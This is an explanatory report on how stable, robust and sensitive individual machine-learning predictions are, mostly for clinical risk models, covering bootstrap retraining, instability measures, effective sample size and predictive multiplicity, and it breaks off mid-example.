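# Showing users how stable, robust and sensitive a machine-learning prediction is

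## What stability, robustness and sensitivity say about one prediction

In supervised machine learning, developers fit a model to examples with known outcomes so that it can predict the outcomes of new cases. Someone who receives such a prediction usually has to act on it, for example by deciding whether to grant a loan or treat a patient now. Stability, robustness and sensitivity are properties of a single prediction that affect how far this person can rely on it. Stability is how little the prediction changes when developers train the model again. Robustness is how much the facts of the case could change before the decision changed, and sensitivity is how strongly each fact affects the prediction. Researchers in statistics, machine learning and human-computer interaction have developed ways to compute and visualize these properties, and have run experiments on whether people decide better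 when they see this information.

### From inputs to a decision

A supervised model for a yes-or-no outcome uses the inputs of a case to predict a probability. The decision depends on which side of a decision threshold that probability falls, where the threshold is the predicted probability at which the recommended action changes. British family doctors use QRISK3 in this way. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes QRISK3 as a model that estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease to inform statin prescribing. For its predecessor, QRISK2, national guidelines set the threshold for a statin at a risk of 10%.

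A small invented model will serve as the example throughout. It has two inputs, a patient's age in years and the level of a blood marker, and it computes

p = sigmoid(−4 + 0.05 × age + 0.8 × marker),

where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Training supplied the numbers −4, 0.05 and 0.8. People chose the threshold, 0.5, which suits a treatment whose needless use does about as much harm as its omission; if omission did more harm, a lower threshold would make sense. For a patient aged 60 with a marker level of 1.0 the sum in the brackets is −4 + 3 + 0.8 = −0.2, so p = 0.45 and the decision is "do not treat".

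The doctor needs to know how far to rely on that prediction. The figure most likely to come with the model is its accuracy on a test set, a collection of cases that the developers kept out of training. If the accuracy is 74%, the doctor knows that about 26 in 100 decisions of this kind are wrong, but not whether the decision for this patient is one of them. The 74% can be an average over many easy cases and a smaller number of near coin-flips, and a patient at 0.45 is one of the near coin-flips.

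Two models with almost the same accuracy can also give the same patient very different predictions. In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) simulated patients with known true risks. They trained several types of model 100 times each, using a fresh sample of 500 patients each time, and applied every trained model to the same 10,000 test patients. Average accuracy differed little between the types, ranging from 72.4% to 73.8%. But for patients with a true risk between 0.4 and 0.5, the middle 95% of the predictions for one patient spanned on average 26 percentage points with logistic regression (the example model's type) and 49 points with a neural network with two hidden layers. Samples of 500 are small, and with 5,000 patients the spans shrank to about 8 and 15 points. Accuracy did not reveal this variation because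 the errors of the different trained models averaged out over the test set.

Before these experiments, *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, a study of cardiovascular prediction in English primary care, had observed that risk models are assessed with measures for whole populations, although doctors use them for individuals. Practitioners seem to share the doubt. In *The State of the Art in Enhancing Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues (2022) asked 27 people with machine-learning experience whether one well-designed performance metric would be enough to judge a model, and most disagreed. The sample was small, however, and the scenario was hypothetical.

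### What varies and what stays fixed

We can write the prediction as f(x; D, s), where x is the inputs of the case, D is the training data, and s is the random seed. The seed is a number that fixes the random parts of training, such as the starting weights of a neural network.

*Stability* is how little f(x; D, s) changes when D or s changes and x stays the same. Riley and colleagues ask how different the model and its predictions would be if the developers had drawn another sample of the same size from the same population. Miller and Blume also consider the seed, because retraining a neural network on the same data can change a patient's predicted risk.

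*Robustness* is how much x can change, with the trained model held fixed, before the decision for the case changes. That amount depends on how change is measured, since somebody has to decide how one year of age compares with one unit of the marker. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), on machine learning in systems that need safety certification, states that the results of any robustness analysis depend strictly on the definitions of "small" and "perturbation".

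*Sensitivity* is how much f(x; D, s) changes for a given change in one input, with the model and the other inputs held fixed. The example patient therefore has two sensitivities, one for age and one for the marker. Neither depends on the threshold. A prediction of 0.95 may drop noticeably when the marker falls and still be robust, because it would have to drop much further to reach 0.5.

Authors use these terms differently. ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), an international standard, defines stability as the extent to which a network's output remains the same when its inputs change. That is close to robustness as defined above and has nothing to do with retraining. The standard defines sensitivity as the extent to which the output varies when inputs change, but adds a note that a more sensitive network is *less* likely to change its outputs when the changes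 are informative, which is hard to reconcile with the definition. A draft of another part of the standard also relates stability to perturbed inputs.

"Robustness" is even more ambiguous. *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024) finds that different communities' definitions overlap only a little. Some machine-learning researchers use the word for withstanding a deliberate attack, while statisticians have long used it for results that a few extreme data points cannot upset. *Assessing Sensitivity of Machine Learning Predictions* (2021) uses it for a model whose predictions hold up when the analyst adds another variable. In the literature on explanations that *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) surveys, "sensitivity" and "stability" often describe the explanation rather than the prediction, for instance the largest change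 in a list of important inputs after a slight change to the case. It is safest to ignore the label and check what each study varied. In this report, stability always refers to retraining, robustness to input changes that reach the threshold, and sensitivity to changes in one input at a time.

A prediction can have one of these properties and lack another. Suppose the developers of the example model had data on a million patients. Retraining would then give almost the same three numbers every time, and the patient's probability would stay at 0.45 or very close to it. The prediction would be extremely stable but still fragile, because 0.45 is just under the threshold and a modest laboratory error in the marker could put the patient on the other side. More training data would not change that. Conversely, a patient may be so far from the threshold of one trained network that no plausible error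 in the inputs would change the decision, yet another training run produces a network that gives a different prediction for the same inputs. In *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, Žliobaitė (2026) distinguishes robustness from measurement stability. A robustness test disturbs the inputs of one trained model, so passing it does not guarantee measurement stability, which is tested by holding the quantity of interest fixed and comparing models from different, equally legitimate training runs.

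A prediction can be both stable and robust and still be wrong. Take a patient aged 30 with a marker level of 0.5, for whom the example model gives p = 0.11. Retraining on plentiful data would barely change this probability, and only a large change of input would raise it to 0.5. But if the probability is accurate, about 11 in 100 such patients will have the outcome, and "do not treat" will have been the wrong decision for them. The data can also cause errors. If the hospital's records systematically missed the outcome in young patients, models trained on those records would agree closely and all repeat the mistake. In the extreme case, a model that ignores its inputs and gives everybody the same probability is perfectly stable and robust, with zero sensitivity to every input, but it cannot tell patients apart. *Assessing Sensitivity of Machine Learning Predictions* notes that a model that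 cannot predict an outcome properly may be stable and highly inaccurate.

### Confidence, calibration and two kinds of uncertainty

Many systems already report a confidence score, the probability a model assigns to its own prediction, but this score does not answer the doctor's question. For the example patient, the predicted outcome is "no event" and the confidence score is 1 − 0.45 = 0.55. The score comes from one trained model and one set of inputs, with no comparison to others, so a score of 0.55 (or 0.95) is compatible with any degree of stability. Within a single simple model, the score is related to robustness, because small input changes can move a probability across the threshold if it is already close. However, the score alone does not show how large an error in age or marker could be without changing the decision.

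Calibration is the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, 70% of the cases to which it assigns a probability of 0.7 have the outcome. Checking this requires a group of cases, because a single patient either has the outcome or does not, and either result is consistent with a predicted probability of 0.45. Riley and colleagues give an example of poor calibration from a validation of a model that predicts five-year recurrence of breast cancer. Among patients with an estimated risk of 0.2, the 95% interval for the actual risk ran from about 0.25 to 0.45. A doctor who relied on the estimate would have been too optimistic about the group, though they acknowledge that chance could partly explain the difference.

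Good calibration is useful, but it does not determine any one patient's risk. A model that uses only age and another that uses only the marker can both be perfectly calibrated, yet give the same patient probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6. Of all the patients to whom the first model assigns 0.3, 30% have the outcome, and of those to whom the second assigns 0.6, 60% do. Žliobaitė points out more generally that well-calibrated models can disagree systematically, so agreement between models has to be checked separately. Even a useless model that gives every patient the overall frequency of the outcome as their probability is calibrated.

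Uncertainty in a prediction can be aleatoric or epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much data is collected, because similar cases have different outcomes. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data or knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Both appear in *Bayesian network-based risk stratification of allergic sensitization using NHANES population data*, which estimated the probability of allergic sensitisation from two blood measurements. Patients with middling levels of the antibody IgE and a normal count of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell, received a probability of 0.443. The study attributes this to a real mixture of sensitised and unsensitised people with these values. Only 36 patients in the data had low IgE and a markedly raised eosinophil count, and their estimate varied a good deal under the bootstrap, which draws new training sets from the original one,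 with replacement, to see how results vary.

Riley and colleagues connect stability with the epistemic part of uncertainty. An unstable prediction is a sign of too little data for the model. The aleatoric part is already in the predicted probability. For example, a doctor might explain a five-year risk of death of 0.3 by saying that 30 of 100 people with the same characteristics would die within five years. The patient still does not know whether they will be among those 30, and retraining the model cannot change that.

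The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on which inputs the model has. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* defines aleatoric uncertainty as what even the best possible function of the inputs would leave unexplained. If the example model were given a second blood test, the patients at 0.45 might separate into some at 0.2 and others at 0.7, and part of what had looked like chance would turn out to be missing information. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) accordingly calls the boundary a modelling decision about where to stop refining. This affects how far a doctor should rely on a prediction, because a doctor who examines the patient often knows things that are not among the inputs.

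Researchers also disagree about what should count as epistemic uncertainty. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) traces the popularity of the two terms in machine learning to work from 2016 and 2017 and argues that the distinction contains contradictions. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, gives an example in which the data leave only two candidate models, one that gives an event a probability of 0 and one that gives it a probability of 1. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it is defined by how much the models disagree, but low if it is defined by how many models remain. Stability as defined above fits the definition based on disagreement.

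Low stability is a reason to doubt a prediction, but high stability is much weaker evidence that the prediction is right. Young (2026), in the preprint *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, raises probably the most serious difficulty with treating agreement as knowledge. In Young's construction, cases are of type A or type B, and all the training data are of type A, with outcomes that follow a fair coin. A hidden switch, equally likely to be on or off, determines the outcome of every type B case. The next type B outcome is completely uncertain, and more type A cases would not change that because they carry no information about the switch. A single type B observation would resolve it. This uncertainty is epistemic, since someone who knew the switch's position would have none, yet more data of the usual kind cannot reduce it. Young also proves that under one form of training, in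 which the training objective fully determines the network's output, separately trained networks converge on the same answer while this uncertainty remains. A hospital would be in a similar position if it retrained its model 100 times and got 100 identical predictions for a kind of patient absent from its records.

### Following and overriding

The person who receives a prediction can follow or override it, and the prediction can be right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes. A probability by itself is neither right nor wrong in a single case, so "right" here refers to the decision it supports, judged against what happened or against an expert verdict. If the example patient would stay well without treatment, a doctor who withholds it follows a right prediction, and one who treats the patient anyway overrides a right prediction, which is underreliance. If the patient would fall ill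 without treatment, withholding it follows a wrong prediction, which is overreliance, and treating the patient is a justified override. Appropriate reliance means following predictions when they are right and overriding them when they are wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on the subject and found several competing ways to measure it, all of which start from these combinations.

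For a long time, much of the field aimed to increase users' trust. The survey by Chatzimparmpas and colleagues organised some 200 papers on visualisation around *enhancing* trust, as its title indicates. But trust is an attitude of the user, whereas trustworthiness is a property of the system, and people often trust systems that do not deserve it. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) argue in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* that increasing trust reduces underreliance but does not prevent overreliance, and that lowering trust reduces overreliance only by making people rely less on every prediction, including the correct ones. On their account, users need to be able to spot reasons not to rely on the system in a particular case.

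*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) shows how an improvement in the overall score can hide this problem. In its experiment, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice that was right for 75% of the cars. The advice came from GPT-5.1, a general-purpose language model, rather than from a model trained for the task, but the same four outcomes apply. One group saw only the overall advice. Another also saw separate assessments based on the photographs and on the specifications, with explanations for each. The table gives the outcomes as percentages of all decisions in each group.

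| Outcome | Overall advice only | With separate assessments and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice, followed | 50.8 | 58.0 |
| Right advice, overridden (underreliance) | 24.2 | 17.0 |
| Wrong advice, followed (overreliance) | 14.1 | 16.1 |
| Wrong advice, overridden | 10.9 | 8.9 |

Correct decisions rose from 61.8% to 66.9% with the richer display because people followed the advice more often. Someone who followed every piece of advice without looking at the cars would have scored 75%. People accepted 77.4% of correct advice, up from 67.8%, and rejected 35.4% of wrong advice, down from 43.8%. Across all four versions of the display, the differences on wrong advice were small enough to be chance, so they don't establish that the richer display made people worse at catching errors. There is also no sign that it made them better.

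The gain depended on the advice being mostly right. If people had followed and overridden the advice at the same rates for a set of cars on which it was right less than about 47% of the time, the richer display would have lowered the share of correct decisions. A model with a threshold of 0.5 can be right less often than that in any group of patients for whom its probabilities are badly wrong, and a general rise in trust would hurt those patients most.

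## How a prediction changes when the model is trained again

A developer usually trains one model on one set of data. To find out how much a patient's prediction depends on that particular data, the developer would ideally collect many more sets of the same size from the same population, train a model on each, and compare the predictions for the patient. This is possible in simulations, which can generate any number of patients. It is rarely possible with real patients, so developers use the bootstrap instead.

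### Training on resampled data

Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, set out a procedure on which several later studies build. The idea itself goes back at least to 1989, when Altman and Andersen bootstrapped a model of patient survival. The steps are:

1. Train the model in the usual way and record its prediction for each patient.
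2. Draw a bootstrap sample as large as the original training set. Some patients will appear in it several times and others not at all.
3. Repeat the whole model-building process on this sample.
4. Use the resulting model to predict the outcomes of the original patients.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are B new models. Riley and Collins recommend a B of at least 200.
6. Summarise how widely the B predictions for each patient spread.

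To isolate the effect of the random seed, the developer skips step 2 and trains the model B times on the original data, with a different seed each time.

The third step is easy to get wrong. If an algorithm selected seven of thirty inputs for the original model, it has to select inputs again in every bootstrap sample, and any settings that the developer tuned on the data have to be tuned again too. A developer who keeps the original choices and re-estimates only the final equation will underestimate the variation. Altman and Andersen found markedly wider intervals for individual patients with the bootstrap than with the final model alone.

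### Stable on average, unstable for individuals

Riley and Collins distinguish four levels of stability: that of the average prediction over the whole population, the distribution of predictions, the predictions for subgroups, and the prediction for an individual. They illustrate the levels with a simulated population in which half the people have the outcome. One input helps predict the outcome and ten are noise. They drew 1,000 training sets of a given size and trained a logistic regression on each with a lasso penalty, which shrinks the weights of the inputs and drops some inputs. They then applied all 1,000 models to the same 100,000 people.

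With 100 people in each training set, even the average prediction was somewhat unstable, ranging from about 0.42 to 0.58 in 95% of the models. For the subgroup with low values of the informative input, the average prediction mostly ranged from 0.1 to 0.3. For one person with a true risk of about 0.5, the predictions ranged from 0.14 to 0.85. With 5,000 people in each training set, the average prediction was between 0.49 and 0.51, but the prediction for a person with a true risk of 0.5 could still be about 0.1 too high or too low.

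Developers often choose the size of their training set with the upper levels in mind. In this simulation, 385 people are enough to estimate the overall risk to within 0.05. At that size, the models' calibration was fairly steady from one training set to the next, but predictions for individuals still varied a great deal. Riley and Collins note that the usual minimum sample sizes are meant for the first two levels and do not guarantee stability at the others. A developer can therefore follow the published advice and still produce a model whose predictions are unreliable for individual patients.

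### Measuring the spread for one patient

Suppose that the developers of the example model retrain it ten times, and that the patient to whom the original model gave 0.45 now receives these predictions, sorted by size:

0.31, 0.38, 0.41, 0.44, 0.45, 0.47, 0.49, 0.53, 0.58, 0.62.

Riley and Collins's first measure is the *mean absolute prediction error*. If p is the original prediction and p₁, …, p_B are the predictions after retraining, it is

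MAPE = (|p₁ − p| + … + |p_B − p|) / B.

The ten refits' differences from 0.45 add up to 0.70, so the MAPE is 0.07. The word "error" is a little misleading, since nobody knows the patient's true risk. Riley and Collins justify it by saying that the differences would be errors if the retrained models gave the true risk.

Their second measure, the *classification instability index*, is the share of retrained models that classify the patient differently from the original model. Here the decision threshold is 0.5 and the original decision is "do not treat". Three of the ten retrained models would lead to treatment, so the index is 0.3.

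Miller and Blume proposed two similar measures in 2026. Their *empirical prediction interval width* is the distance between the 2.5th and the 97.5th percentile of the predictions:

ePIW = Q₀.₉₇₅ − Q₀.₀₂₅.

Ten values are too few to pin down these percentiles, but a common way of interpolating between them gives about 0.33 and 0.61, and so a width of about 0.29. Their *empirical decision flip rate* is the flip rate: the number of pairs of retrained models that disagree about the decision, divided by the number of all pairs,

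eDFR = (disagreeing pairs) / (B(B − 1)/2).

Ten refits form 45 pairs. A pair disagrees if one refit is above the threshold and the other is below it. Three refits are above and seven are below, so 3 × 7 = 21 pairs disagree, and the flip rate is 21/45 = 0.47.

The same ten numbers give an instability of 0.3 by one measure and 0.47 by the other because the classification instability index compares every refit with the original model, while the flip rate compares the refits only with each other. If k of the B refits give predictions above the threshold, the flip rate is 2k(B − k) / (B(B − 1)), which is largest when the refits split evenly. Miller and Blume give its range as 0 to 1, but with only two possible decisions it cannot exceed B / (2(B − 1)), or about 0.505 for 100 refits. A flip rate of 0.47 may look like the middle of the scale, but it is close to the maximum.

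One measure can also be high when the other is low. If nine of the ten refits had been above 0.5, the index would be 0.9, because nearly every refit would lead to a different decision from the one the doctor received. The flip rate would be only 9/45 = 0.2, because the refits would mostly agree with each other. The index is more relevant to a doctor who already has a prediction from a particular model. The flip rate describes the training procedure, so it is more useful to someone choosing between procedures.

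Ten refits are enough for an illustration but too few for practical use. If the true share of refits above the threshold were 0.3, an estimate from ten refits would have a standard error of about 0.14, compared with about 0.03 for 200 refits.

### Training size, model type and settings

Riley and Collins applied the procedure to data from GUSTO-I, a trial of 40,830 heart-attack patients, 2,851 (7%) of whom died within 30 days. The models used seven inputs, including age and blood pressure problems, to predict death. The random forests in the table average the predictions of many decision trees.

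| Model | Patients available | Average MAPE |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 40,830 | 0.0027 |
| Logistic regression | 300 | 0.03 |
| Logistic regression with lasso | 752 | 0.019 |
| Random forest, software's default settings | 752 | 0.047 |
| Random forest, shallow trees | 752 | 0.019 |
| Random forest, shallow trees, 300 patients held back for recalibration | 752 | 0.045 |

An average of 0.03 is large relative to the average risk of death, which was only 0.07. Some patients' predictions also changed much more than the average. With 300 patients in the training data, the highest MAPE for an individual was 0.17, and the retrained models' predictions for someone with an original prediction of 0.5 ranged from 0.1 to 0.8.

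The choice of settings affected stability as much as the type of model did. With default settings, the forest was far less stable than the lasso model, but limiting its trees to a depth of three removed the difference. In the last row, Riley and Collins held back 300 patients to correct the forest's calibration, which left only 452 for training, and the instability more than doubled. They could see this increase only because they repeated the random split in every bootstrap sample.

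The lasso model's average MAPE was 0.027 for women and 0.017 for men. Riley and Collins consider this difference too small for immediate concern. They suggest that it may be due to women's somewhat higher predicted risks, since predictions near zero have less room to vary.

### New data or a new seed

Retraining on new data changes the patients from whom the model learns. Changing only the seed keeps the patients, the type of model and the settings the same, so any change in the prediction is arbitrary in a stronger sense. Miller and Blume measured both effects, with 100 refits per model, in the simulation described earlier and in GUSTO-I. The simulated patients had five inputs, two of them noise, and the threshold was about 0.53. For GUSTO-I, they drew training sets without replacement from the much larger trial as a substitute for fresh patients. They did not use the bootstrap to produce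 new data in either case. To study the seed, they kept one training set and varied the starting weights and the order of the training cases.

The table gives the average interval widths for patients with a true risk between 0.4 and 0.5. Two of the logistic regressions use a standard solver that always finds the same solution for the same data. The third uses stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for neural networks, which improves the model in small steps, each based on a small random sample of cases.

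| Model | 500 patients, new data | 500 patients, new seed | 5,000 patients, new data | 5,000 patients, new seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, standard solver | 0.260 | 0 | 0.081 | 0 |
| Logistic regression with polynomial terms, standard solver | 0.407 | 0 | 0.130 | 0 |
| Logistic regression, stochastic gradient descent | 0.240 | 0.083 | 0.114 | 0.105 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 0.389 | 0.107 | 0.128 | 0.069 |
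| Neural network, two hidden layers | 0.491 | 0.137 | 0.154 | 0.093 |

Miller and Blume's figures for 500 patients do not support their conclusion that, for models with more parameters than training cases, the seed alone can cause variation "comparable" to that from resampling the entire training set. For the two-layer network, which has 33,841 parameters, the width with a new seed is 28% of the width with new data. If width is proportional to standard deviation, a new seed produces about 8% as much variance as new data. The flip rate is 0.062 with a new seed and 0.398 with new data.

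The claim is more defensible with 5,000 patients. For the two-layer network, changing only the seed then gives a width that is 60% of the width with new data, mainly because the effect of new data has shrunk. Having ten times as many patients reduced that effect by a factor of 3.2, as expected if the spread falls with the square root of the sample size, but reduced the seed effect by a factor of only 1.5. Developers with a lot of data therefore have more reason to worry about the seed relative to sampling, even though the total instability is smaller.

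The two effects are closest in size for a logistic regression with just six parameters. When it is trained by stochastic gradient descent on 5,000 patients, the widths are 0.105 and 0.114, while the standard solver removes the seed effect entirely. This suggests that the training method matters at least as much as the size of the model, and it also explains why this model gained less from additional data than the others. Flexibility also affects stability, and not only in neural networks. With 500 patients, the logistic regression with polynomial terms was slightly less stable than the one-layer network.

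A decision can be stable even when the interval is wide. With 500 patients and new data, the two-layer network had an average interval width of 0.411 for patients with a true risk between 0.2 and 0.3, but a flip rate of only 0.022, because few of the predictions reached the threshold. Miller and Blume found a similar pattern in GUSTO-I. The networks' predictions varied most for patients at high risk, and because the threshold was about 0.07, much of the variation did not change whether a patient counted as high-risk. The variation would still matter to a doctor who wanted to know whether the risk of death was 0.2 or 0.5.

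### Reporting uncertainty with the risk

Most risk calculators give a single number. Riley and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper in the *BMJ* that developers should also report how uncertain that number is. The CRASH calculator, for patients with traumatic brain injury, already does so. For a hypothetical 54-year-old, it gives a 0.59 risk of death or severe disability within six months, with a 95% interval from 0.477 to 0.693. Every value in that range is high, so the doctor can treat the patient as high risk. The same 0.59 would be of little help if the interval ran from 0.081 to 0.891.

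They give five reasons for showing users how much predictions vary. A single number hides the variation between the models that developers might have produced. Seeing this variation helps doctors and policymakers decide whether to rely on a model or look for more evidence, and it helps reviewers and regulators recognise models trained on too little data. Wide intervals can also reveal that a model works less well for some groups than others, particularly people with rare combinations of characteristics. Finally, patients may ask how sure the doctor is.

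For a single decision, the need for more evidence is the most practical of these reasons. Riley and colleagues suggest calculating what share of a patient's distribution lies on each side of the threshold. A split of 60% to 40% might justify getting more information before acting. The example patient's refits split 70% to 30%, so a second blood test could be worthwhile if it is cheap and the decision can wait.

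If a treatment decision cannot wait, the spread of plausible risks adds little, because the expected benefit depends on the patient's average risk over those values. Two patients with the same average should receive the same treatment, even if one interval is much wider. Riley and colleagues largely accept this, quoting Vickers and colleagues' remark that decision analysis identifies the best decision for now, while uncertainty shows whether further research is warranted.

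They add, however, that taking uncertainty into account can change the predicted risk itself. In their example, a man would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 0.05. The fitted equation gives 0.051, which favours the biopsy, but the mean of his bootstrap distribution is 0.047, which does not. They consider the mean more accurate. This is debatable because it treats the bootstrap distribution as a description of what his risk might be. A textbook bootstrap correction for bias would raise the estimate instead. The retrained models' predictions average 0.004 lower than the original model's, so the original estimate is probably about 0.004 too low as well. Correcting it would give 0.055, which favours the biopsy. Perhaps a prediction this close to the threshold should not decide whether he has the biopsy.

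Riley and Collins had been more cautious, calling such intervals "stability intervals" and rejecting the term "confidence interval" because it would imply that the patient's true risk probably lies inside. In their view, the interval shows only how much the patient's predicted risk varies among models built in one particular way.

Riley and colleagues want developers to quantify uncertainty, but they do not think doctors should always tell patients about it. Even a single risk is hard to explain, and an interval around it may cause anxiety. Patients may also respond differently to the same interval. If a model puts the risk of prostate cancer at 0.005 with an interval from 0.001 to 0.10, a man of 85 with several other illnesses may see no need for a biopsy, while a healthy man of 40 may worry about the 0.10 and ask for more tests. The patient groups they consulted generally wanted to know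 about the uncertainty, and one member called disclosure "ethically mandatory". These views came from conversations rather than experiments on how patients decide.

### Uncertainty as a number of similar patients

An interval on a probability is abstract for a patient. A more intuitive measure expresses the variance of a prediction as a number of similar patients. *Effective sample size* (2023) proposed this measure for regression models, and *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions* (Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues, 2025) extended it to other types of model.

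Imagine that a doctor had no model but had observed N patients exactly like the present one, and estimated the risk as the share of them who had the outcome. If the true risk is p, the variance of that share is p(1 − p)/N. The effective sample size N* is the N for which this variance equals the variance of the model's prediction:

N* = p(1 − p) / Var(prediction).

For the example patient, p(1 − p) is 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475 and the variance of the ten refits' predictions is about 0.0086, so N* is about 29. The prediction is as uncertain as a proportion estimated from 29 similar patients, regardless of how many patients were in the training data.

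Thomassen and colleagues trained five types of model on the 23,034 American patients in GUSTO-I. When tested on the remaining patients, the five were almost equally good at separating those who died from those who survived. The median effective sample size, however, was 2,532 for logistic regression, 1,930 for an elastic net (a relative of the lasso), 353 for XGBoost (which adds up many small decision trees), 193 for a neural network and 4 for a random forest. Even with logistic regression, one patient had an effective sample size of 12.

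The phrase "number of similar patients" can mislead, though. With logistic regression, some effective sample sizes were larger than the whole training set, up to 63,125. These patients all had extremely low predicted risks, which increase the effective sample size. In a logistic regression, the variance of the prediction is roughly [p(1 − p)]² × V, where V is the variance of the weighted sum of inputs before it is turned into a probability. The effective sample size N* is therefore about 1 / (p(1 − p)V), so for the same V it is about 25 times as large at a risk of 0.01 as at 0.5. A regression also uses information from dissimilar patients, because it assumes that each input has the same kind of effect for all patients. If that assumption is wrong, the effective sample size will be too large.

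Thomassen and colleagues suggest telling patients that a prediction "is effectively based on X people with similar age, sex, and disease stage". They expect this to prompt useful questions, such as whether any of those people were women if the model did not include sex. Further research is needed on whether patients understand the number correctly, since they could easily take it for a literal count.

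### What retraining leaves out

All these measures depend on the training data being representative of the patients for whom doctors will use the model. The bootstrap only resamples the available patients, so it cannot show how the model would perform in a different hospital or population. Miller and Blume likewise say that their measures do not cover errors in the recorded outcomes or changes in the population. Riley and colleagues stress that developers must first aim for good calibration, because otherwise the interval describes the uncertainty of a systematically wrong prediction.

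The bootstrap also doesn't capture all the variation caused by the developer's own choices. Thomassen and colleagues note that it can include automated choices, such as the selection of inputs, but not the possibility that another developer might have considered different models or optimised a different measure. Such choices can matter a great deal to a patient. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, a study of deep vein thrombosis, found that models with similar overall performance gave very different predictions for the same individuals.

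The bootstrap may misestimate even the variation it is meant to capture. Riley and Collins warn that in a small data set an unusual patient may appear several times in one bootstrap sample and have too much influence. For many machine-learning models, there is also no mathematical guarantee that resampling patients gives the right variance. Thomassen and colleagues tested this with simulated data where they could approximate the correct answer. Resampling worked well for logistic regression and the elastic net. For random forests it substantially overestimated the effective sample size, making predictions look more stable than they were. For neural networks it underestimated the effective sample size, making predictions look less stable than they were.

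A *parametric* bootstrap was more accurate for all the models. It generates new outcomes from the risks the fitted model predicts and retrains the model on them. However, the test suited this method because the simulated outcomes came from a fitted model of the same type. The advantage could be smaller with real patients, whose outcomes follow no such model.

The computation needed for retraining depends on the model. Two hundred refits of a small logistic regression take little time. The estimated variances and covariances of its coefficients also yield an interval for any patient without retraining, although this ignores any earlier selection of inputs. For a large neural network, 200 refits may be impractical. To test the bootstrap, Thomassen and colleagues had to run it 100 times for each type of model, which meant about 20,000 refits. To keep this feasible, they used a sample of 2,812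 patients and did not tune the settings again for each refit.

Doctors cannot retrain the model because they don't have the training data. Thomassen and colleagues therefore propose that developers save a compact version of every retrained model and deliver these with the main model. The software would then run a new patient's details through all of them and calculate the spread of their predictions. For the example model, developers would need to store three numbers for each refit.

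### Making predictions more stable

More training data is the most dependable way to make predictions more stable, but halving the spread takes about four times as many patients. Developers can use a program from Riley et al. (2025) to calculate how many patients a model needs for its individual predictions of the time until an event to be stable enough. Where no more data is available, a simpler or more constrained model often helps. In a further experiment with 752 heart-attack patients, Riley and Collins added 20 meaningless inputs to the seven real ones. The lasso reduced the average MAPE from 0.038 to 0.029, but for someone with a predicted risk of 0.3, the predictions still ranged from about 0.1 to 0.6. Fixing the seed makes the result reproducible, but it hides the prediction's dependence on the seed without reducing it.

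Another option is to average the predictions of many retrained models, since their deviations partly cancel out. The resulting ensemble is more stable than a single model but harder to explain, because its members may use the inputs in different ways. Matijevic and Yau (2026), in *Bootstrapping-Based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, try to obtain the same benefit in a single neural network. Regularisation means adding a penalty to the quantity that training minimises. They first train 200 networks on bootstrap samples, and then train the final network to minimise

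(misfit to the data) + λ × (average distance from the bootstrap networks' predictions),

where the distance is the absolute difference between the logarithms of the predicted probabilities and λ controls the strength of the penalty.

The method brought predictions for test patients closer to the median prediction of the bootstrap networks. Compared with an ordinary network, the average distance from that median fell from 0.059 to 0.019 on GUSTO-I, from 0.088 to 0.057 on data from the Framingham study of heart disease, and from 0.092 to 0.071 on a data set of seriously ill hospital patients. The ensembles came even closer to the median. The networks trained with the method separated patients with the outcome from those without it about as well as the ordinary networks did.

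These figures are weaker evidence of stability than they appear. The median of a set of numbers minimises the average absolute distance to them, so the penalty pulls the network towards the same point from which Matijevic and Yau then measure its distance. A direct test would draw a new training set, repeat the entire procedure, including the 200 bootstrap networks, and compare the two final predictions for the same patient. The method may well pass, because a median of many refits should vary less than a single refit.

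For 87% of predictions on GUSTO-I, the ordinary network used for comparison was further from the bootstrap median than more than 95% of the bootstrap networks were. If it were a typical result of the same training process, this should happen for about 5% of predictions, and in the simulated data it happened for 6%. Either the ordinary network differed systematically from the bootstrap networks, or a single unlucky training run shifted nearly all its predictions at once. In both cases, part of the improvement on GUSTO-I may be due to a poor comparison model, and repeating the comparison with many ordinary networks would show how much.

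## When equally accurate models disagree about a case

Retraining shows how much a prediction varies when the developer keeps the same method. The developer could also have chosen another type of model, other settings or another way of coding the inputs, and several of the resulting models may be about equally accurate on the test set. If they give the same patient different predictions, the doctor can't use accuracy to choose between them. Researchers call the existence of such models predictive multiplicity. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

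### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Measuring predictive multiplicity requires a rule for which models count as equally good. Let L(f) be the loss of a model f, for instance the share of test cases it gets wrong, and let f* be the best model available. The *Rashomon set* for a tolerance ε contains every model with

L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε.

With ε = 0.01, a model in the set may be wrong on one more case in a hundred than the best model.

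Marx, Calmon and Ustun proposed two measures in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2020). Both compare the models in the set with f₀, the model that the developer chose:

- *Ambiguity* is the share of cases on which at least one model in the set disagrees with f₀.
- *Discrepancy* is the largest share of cases on which any single model in the set disagrees with f₀.

In this invented example, the developer chose model A.

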